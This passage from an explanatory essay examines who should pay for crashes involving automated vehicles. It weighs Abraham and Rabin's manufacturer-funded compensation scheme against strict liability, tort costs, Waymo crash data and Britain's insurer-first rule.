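These are reasons for waiting until automated vehicles are common, but they don't justify 25 percent in particular. Abraham and Rabin call the figure a "placeholder" and say the best one may depend on whether Level 4 or Level 5 vehicles dominate. Level 4 cars can drive themselves only in some places, so a country full of them might still have a lot of human driving.

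The number of automated cars on the road is still far below the trigger. The United States has roughly 285 million registered vehicles. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, recalled 3,871 driving systems in June 2026.

- Automated share: 3,871 ÷ 285 million = 0.0014 percent, or about one vehicle in 74,000
- Vehicles needed: 285 million × 0.25 = about 71 million
- Growth needed: 71 million ÷ 3,871 = about 18,400 times

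Even if other operators brought the total to 10,000 automated vehicles, that would be only one vehicle in 28,500. If Waymo's fleet doubled every year, it would take about 14 years to reach 71 million vehicles, the 25 percent trigger. The forecasts that Abraham and Rabin cite vary widely. One study put adoption of high-level automation by 2045 at 24.8 percent on conservative assumptions, just under the trigger, and 87.2 percent on optimistic ones.

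Registrations may also be the wrong measure, because a robotaxi can work all day while a private car sits parked. If each automated vehicle drove four times as far as a conventional one, automated vehicles would account for a quarter of all miles at only about 8 percent of registrations. They are also likely to concentrate in particular cities, so a single national trigger could leave San Francisco under the old law long after robotaxis had become common there.

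### Crashes that other people cause

Abraham and Rabin worry about compensating careless drivers, but Wansley (2021), in *The End of Accidents*, worries more about manufacturers avoiding liability. Using data from real-world autonomous driving, he found that the most advanced automated vehicles rarely caused crashes but often failed to avoid preventable crashes caused by other people's errors. Comparative negligence lets a company escape some or all of the cost of these crashes, so companies have too little reason to develop technology that would prevent them.

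Suppose an automated-car company could spend $1 million on an improvement that would prevent $3 million in injuries to careless drivers. If juries assign the company 20 percent of the blame, the improvement saves it only $600,000, so the company has no financial reason to make the change. Wansley would therefore drop comparative negligence and make the company responsible, regardless of fault, for every crash in which its vehicle touches another vehicle, a person or property. The improvement would then save the company the full $3 million.

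The obvious objection to Wansley's rule is that a drunk driver who hit a robotaxi could collect from its maker. The rule would probably not make people drive much worse, since they would still risk injury and prosecution. But it would add to the cost of automated driving even where no affordable improvement could have prevented the crash, which would be perverse if it kept people in more dangerous conventional cars.

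Later crash data support the first half of Wansley's finding. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied liability claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles. Such claims are a rough measure of crashes for which Waymo might be to blame. The researchers came from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims and 88 percent fewer property damage claims than human-driven cars in Swiss Re's data. Compared with newer human-driven cars, the reductions were 90 and 86 percent.

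The second half now looks dated, at least for Waymo. Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), all Waymo researchers, counted crashes regardless of fault in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human-driven vehicles of similar types on similar roads in the same cities. If one driver is to blame for a typical intersection crash, a car that never made a mistake but was no better than a human at avoiding other drivers' mistakes would have only about half as many crashes. A 96 percent drop means that Waymo's cars also avoid most of the intersection crashes that other drivers would have caused. Wansley's incentive argument still applies to the remaining crashes, but there are far fewer of them than his 2021 finding might suggest.

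Waymo's published figures also come close to the 80 to 90 percent fall that Abraham and Rabin expected. In 96 million driverless miles through June 2025, the company reported 80 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 91 percent fewer with a serious injury or worse. Waymo supplied the mileage and made the comparison itself, but it has to report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the count. The figures are weak evidence about deaths, because American traffic kills only a little over one person per 100 million miles, and about freeways, where Waymo had carried few passengers by then.

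A lower crash rate for Waymo's cars would have a limited effect on the national total while most vehicles still have human drivers. If a quarter of vehicles had 80 percent fewer crashes and all vehicles were driven equally far, the total would fall by only about 20 percent. The country could therefore reach Abraham and Rabin's trigger while still having most of its current number of crashes, nearly all involving a human driver.

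In a 2018 Jotwell review of Abraham and Rabin's draft, torts scholar Ellen Bublick pointed out that cars would still crash in snow and on badly designed roads even if no humans drove. She expects the setting of a crash to matter at least as much after automation as before, and adds newer hazards such as a faulty road network or the theft of valuable metals from "smart" roadways. Someone would still have to decide whether to attribute a crash to the vehicle, the weather or the road.

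Abraham and Rabin avoid part of this problem because the MER fund would pay whether or not the car was defective. If a robotaxi slides on ice into a cyclist, the fund pays because the injury arises out of the vehicle's operation. This can be defended because the company chose to send the car out on an icy day. It is harder to justify making the fund pay for an injury caused by a badly designed junction, because the company didn't build it. Abraham and Rabin would let the victim sue whoever was responsible for the road, though they note that governments are often immune from such suits. Bublick suggests that regulators might instead fine the maker for each driving error, such as running a red light, whether or not anyone was hurt. Nobody would then have to decide how much of an injury was due to the car and how much to the rain.

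## What lawsuits cost and what injured people receive

Working out whether the car, a driver or the weather caused a crash requires paying lawyers and experts. Abraham and Rabin object both to "needlessly contentious and costly" lawsuits and to leaving victims unpaid because software is complex. High costs also leave victims unpaid, because nobody files a claim that costs more to prove than it is worth.

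### Where the money goes

Abraham and Rabin support the complaint about cost with four figures, all in one footnote:

- In 1970, New York's insurance department found that transaction costs took 56 cents of every premium dollar.
- In 1986, James Kakalik and Nicholas Pace of the research institute RAND found that 52 percent of the money spent on car-accident lawsuits reached plaintiffs.
- In 1987, Deborah Hensler and colleagues, also at RAND, put the two sides' legal fees at 45 cents of every dollar spent.
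- In 1991, Stephen Carroll and RAND colleagues estimated that a true no-fault system would cut transaction costs from 33 to 26 percent.

The newest figure was 28 years old when the article appeared. All four figures come from ordinary car accidents, and none concerns defective software. Kakalik and Pace left out claims that never reached court, which are usually cheaper to resolve. The 1991 estimate weakly supports a large reform, because a system that ignored fault entirely would have saved only seven percentage points.

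*Tort Costs in America* (McKnight and Hinton 2022) gives more recent figures, based on insurance data for 2020. The right-hand column below includes product liability, but also unrelated claims such as those against company directors.

| Where the money went | Car accidents | Other insured business and professional liability |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 55% | 45% |
| Both sides' legal and claims-handling costs | 11% | 30% |
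| Insurers' other costs and profit | 34% | 25% |

In car cases, insurers' overhead and profit took three times as much as the legal work. The pandemic probably inflated that ratio, because people drove less in 2020 and had fewer crashes to claim for. According to an earlier edition of the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform's report, 68 percent of the money reached claimants in 2016 and about 12 percent went to legal work. MER, the manufacturer-paid fund, might reduce the overhead because nobody would have to sell its coverage to individual drivers. But that saving would not depend on whether defects are hard to prove.

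The right-hand column is better evidence for Abraham and Rabin. For every dollar that claimants received, legal and claims-handling costs came to about 20 cents in car cases and 67 cents in the other group. If crashes become product cases, the legal cost of compensating each victim could rise a great deal. These figures are rough because McKnight and Hinton assumed, without measuring, that claimants' legal costs were a third higher than defendants'. Their publisher, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, is a business lobby that is backing Tesla's appeal in the Benavides case.

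Even so, total legal spending might not rise. If automated vehicles cut injuries by 80 percent and the legal cost per dollar of compensation rose from 20 to 67 cents, total legal spending would fall by about a third. The country could afford such litigation, but Abraham and Rabin object that it would be wasteful. Public compensation schemes do seem cheaper to run. According to *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability*, transaction costs take 54 percent of direct spending on tort cases, compared with 20 percent in state workers' compensation (not counting claimants' lawyers) and 15 percent in the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

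### Why small claims may go unfiled

American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings and earn nothing if they lose. A lawyer will therefore take a case only if

fee share × chance of winning × damages > unrecovered costs.

In a hypothetical case, a lawyer charges one-third of any recovery, has a 40 percent chance of proving that the driving software was defective, and must spend $150,000 on experts and testing.

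- Expected fee: 1/3 × 0.40 = 13.3 percent of the damages
- Damages needed: $150,000 ÷ 0.133 = $1.125 million

Someone with a broken leg and $60,000 in losses would not find a lawyer on these terms, even with a strong claim. But the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Many fee agreements let the lawyer deduct the costs from a successful client's award. The lawyer then loses the $150,000 only in the 60 percent of cases that fail, and the threshold drops to $675,000. Uniform software could also lower the threshold, because the same fault could injure several people. If ten people shared the cost of proving the fault, the original threshold of $1.125 million would fall to $112,500 each.

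Most car-injury claims are far smaller than these sums. The Insurance Research Council examined more than 7.4 million injury claims that private car insurers paid between mid-2017 and mid-2022. The average payment for bodily injury rose from about $14,000 to just over $20,000.

Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, compared roughly 82,000 negligence cases involving vehicles with 4,700 product liability cases in *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017). The median award to a winning plaintiff was about $30,000 for negligence and $2 million for product liability. Defendants won 35 percent of the negligence verdicts and 53 percent of the product verdicts. Smith suggests that the cost of product cases may discourage people with less severe injuries from pursuing them.

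There appears to be no public data on what robotaxi companies pay to settle injury claims. The study by Waymo and Swiss Re researchers counted claims but did not report what claimants received. A company might well pay a $20,000 claim to avoid bad publicity or the higher cost of fighting it. But it has less reason to pay if it knows that no lawyer would take the case to court.

### A defendant that can pay

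Smith nevertheless concludes that product liability is "probably compatible" with automated driving. He expects companies to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of crash costs. In one of his scenarios, automated driving halves those costs and the companies pay 54 percent of what remains. Their share would be about $950 a year for each vehicle, or 8 cents a mile, which is close to what motorists were already paying for insurance. If crash costs fell by 80 percent, their share would be about $380 a year.

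Smith's argument is a good response to the fear that liability will keep automated vehicles off the road, but a weaker one to Abraham and Rabin. His estimate assumes that claims against manufacturers cost no more to pursue than claims against drivers, which is the point in dispute. He also concedes that if success rates and awards stay the same, the shift to product liability would generally leave only claims for significant injuries worth pursuing.

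He is more optimistic about what could change those rates, such as the malfunction theory and clear crash recordings. Some developers may also pay quickly when their product has clearly failed, perhaps through the claims departments that car insurers already run.

Smith also argues that winning a lawsuit against a driver often brings little money. When he wrote, most states required drivers to carry only $25,000 of liability insurance for a death, and some drivers had no insurance. The median household's net worth was $69,000 in 2011. About a dozen states made rental companies pay for their customers' careless driving until Congress ended this in 2005. The industry put the cost at more than $100 million a year, much of which victims probably could not have collected from the drivers.

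Suppose a crash causes $1.5 million in losses. If the driver has $25,000 of insurance and no savings, the victim will collect only $25,000, even if the driver was obviously to blame. A 40 percent chance of collecting the full amount from a robotaxi company is worth $600,000 on average, before legal costs. Someone with a catastrophic injury can therefore be better off with a difficult claim against a rich company than an easy one against a poor driver. But the person with the broken leg is better off with $25,000 from a driver's insurer than with a claim that no lawyer will take.

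### What victims would give up for certainty

MER would pay both of these people, but within limits. Abraham and Rabin call the amounts a working assumption.

| Loss | What MER would pay |
|---|---|
| Medical care | No overall limit, but patients pay small charges |
| Lost wages | Up to $1 million, rising with inflation |
| Permanent or long-term injury | Up to $500,000 for pain and other non-financial harm, according to a schedule |
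| Death | Up to $1 million, depending on the heirs' ages and relationship to the victim |

Abraham and Rabin admit that the wage limit would hurt young people with high earnings and lasting disabilities. They defend it as fair because the cost of MER would be part of a vehicle's price, so a higher limit would make poorer buyers pay to protect the incomes of richer ones. Buyers who wanted more protection could pay for extra coverage, perhaps up to $10 million, for themselves and anyone else injured in connection with their vehicle.

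In Smith's data on product liability cases over deaths in vehicles, the median award to winning plaintiffs was about $5 million, but defendants won 64 percent of the verdicts. The median public settlement was $700,000. MER's maximum of $1 million is much less than the median award but more than the median public settlement, and the victim's family would not risk getting nothing.

People with minor injuries would also receive less under MER, at least where the fault is clear. Claimants in the Insurance Research Council's data received about $2 in total for every dollar of medical bills, partly because settlements include money for pain. MER would pay for pain only if the injury was permanent or long-term. It would cover the medical bills and lost wages of someone who recovered fully from a broken arm, but not the months of discomfort.

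Some claims would still be disputed under MER. The fund might deny that the crash caused a claimant's back problem, or that the crash arose out of the vehicle's operation. An administrative law judge, who decides such claims without a jury, would then rule, using only the documents where possible. Abraham and Rabin acknowledge that hearings in other no-fault programmes have become more adversarial, but they expect MER to avoid this because few of its decisions would require much discretion.

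### The disappointing record of no-fault insurance

No-fault car insurance mostly failed to deliver the savings its supporters had promised American states. David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor who favours strict liability for automated vehicles, gave this as his reason for rejecting a no-fault scheme. Abraham and Rabin reply that the earlier schemes were very different from their own proposal, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER), and dated from a time when drivers caused the crashes.

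Their reply is convincing on safety incentives, since a manufacturer can redesign its software and a driver's own insurer cannot, but it is less convincing on medical costs. Abraham and Rabin cite Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, who found that no-fault insurance cost more than expected largely because it paid for medical care before health insurance did. Michigan, whose no-fault law guaranteed unlimited medical benefits for decades, had some of the highest car insurance premiums in the country before it let drivers choose lower limits in 2020.

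MER would also be the primary payer, with no overall limit on medical benefits. Abraham and Rabin chose this so that manufacturers would bear the full cost of injuries. To discourage waste, they suggest charging patients $25 for an office visit and up to 10 percent of a hospital bill, with a ceiling of perhaps $1,000. With that ceiling, a patient with a $200,000 bill would pay half of one percent. This would protect victims from large bills but do little to control spending on the most expensive treatment.

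### Another argument for strict liability

Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would also make manufacturers pay without proof of a defect, but for different reasons. Writing for the Cato Institute in 2019, he argued that judges and juries are bad at weighing the costs and benefits of safety features. Manufacturers may overspend on features that impress juries if they expect courts to demand too much, or spend too little if they expect courts to accept industry custom.

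Logue also objects that health insurers, disability insurers and taxpayers bear much of the cost of crashes. People don't pay higher premiums for that insurance, or higher taxes, for driving badly or buying a dangerous car. He would make manufacturers pay for injuries and property damage arising from the use of any new car, including one with a human driver, but probably only for the financial losses. Automated vehicles would then have a price advantage if they crashed less.

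Even if courts got around the difficulty of understanding driving software by judging its results, Logue would still object that manufacturers don't pay for crashes that no reasonable design could have prevented, so cars are too cheap and too many are sold. But he recognises that medical costs are a difficulty. He thinks health insurers are better than car insurers at preventing wasteful treatment, which is a reason to let them keep managing care even if manufacturers eventually pay for it.

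### Britain's insurer-first rule

Britain has a way to pay victims promptly without abolishing lawsuits over defects. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, though it can pay less if the victim's carelessness contributed to the accident. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else legally responsible, including the manufacturer.

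Under this rule, the person with the broken leg would not need a software expert, and the person with $1.5 million in losses would not face MER's limits. Any argument about the algorithm would be between an insurer and a manufacturer, who can both afford experts and may have enough crashes in common to settle many claims at once.

The insurer must still prove a defect to recover under product liability. If it can't, it bears the cost and eventually passes it on to whoever pays the premiums. For a robotaxi, that is probably the company running the service, which can demand better software. Owners of private cars pay their own premiums but have no control over how the car drives, which is why Abraham and Rabin reject owner-paid insurance. Higher premiums might steer buyers away from dangerous models, but Abraham and Rabin consider this a much weaker incentive than charging the manufacturer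 directly.

The British rule has been in force since April 2021, but it covers only vehicles that the government has listed as self-driving. The government had listed none by May 2024, when Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act to replace the list with an authorisation scheme. Ministers have been aiming to complete that scheme in the second half of 2027.
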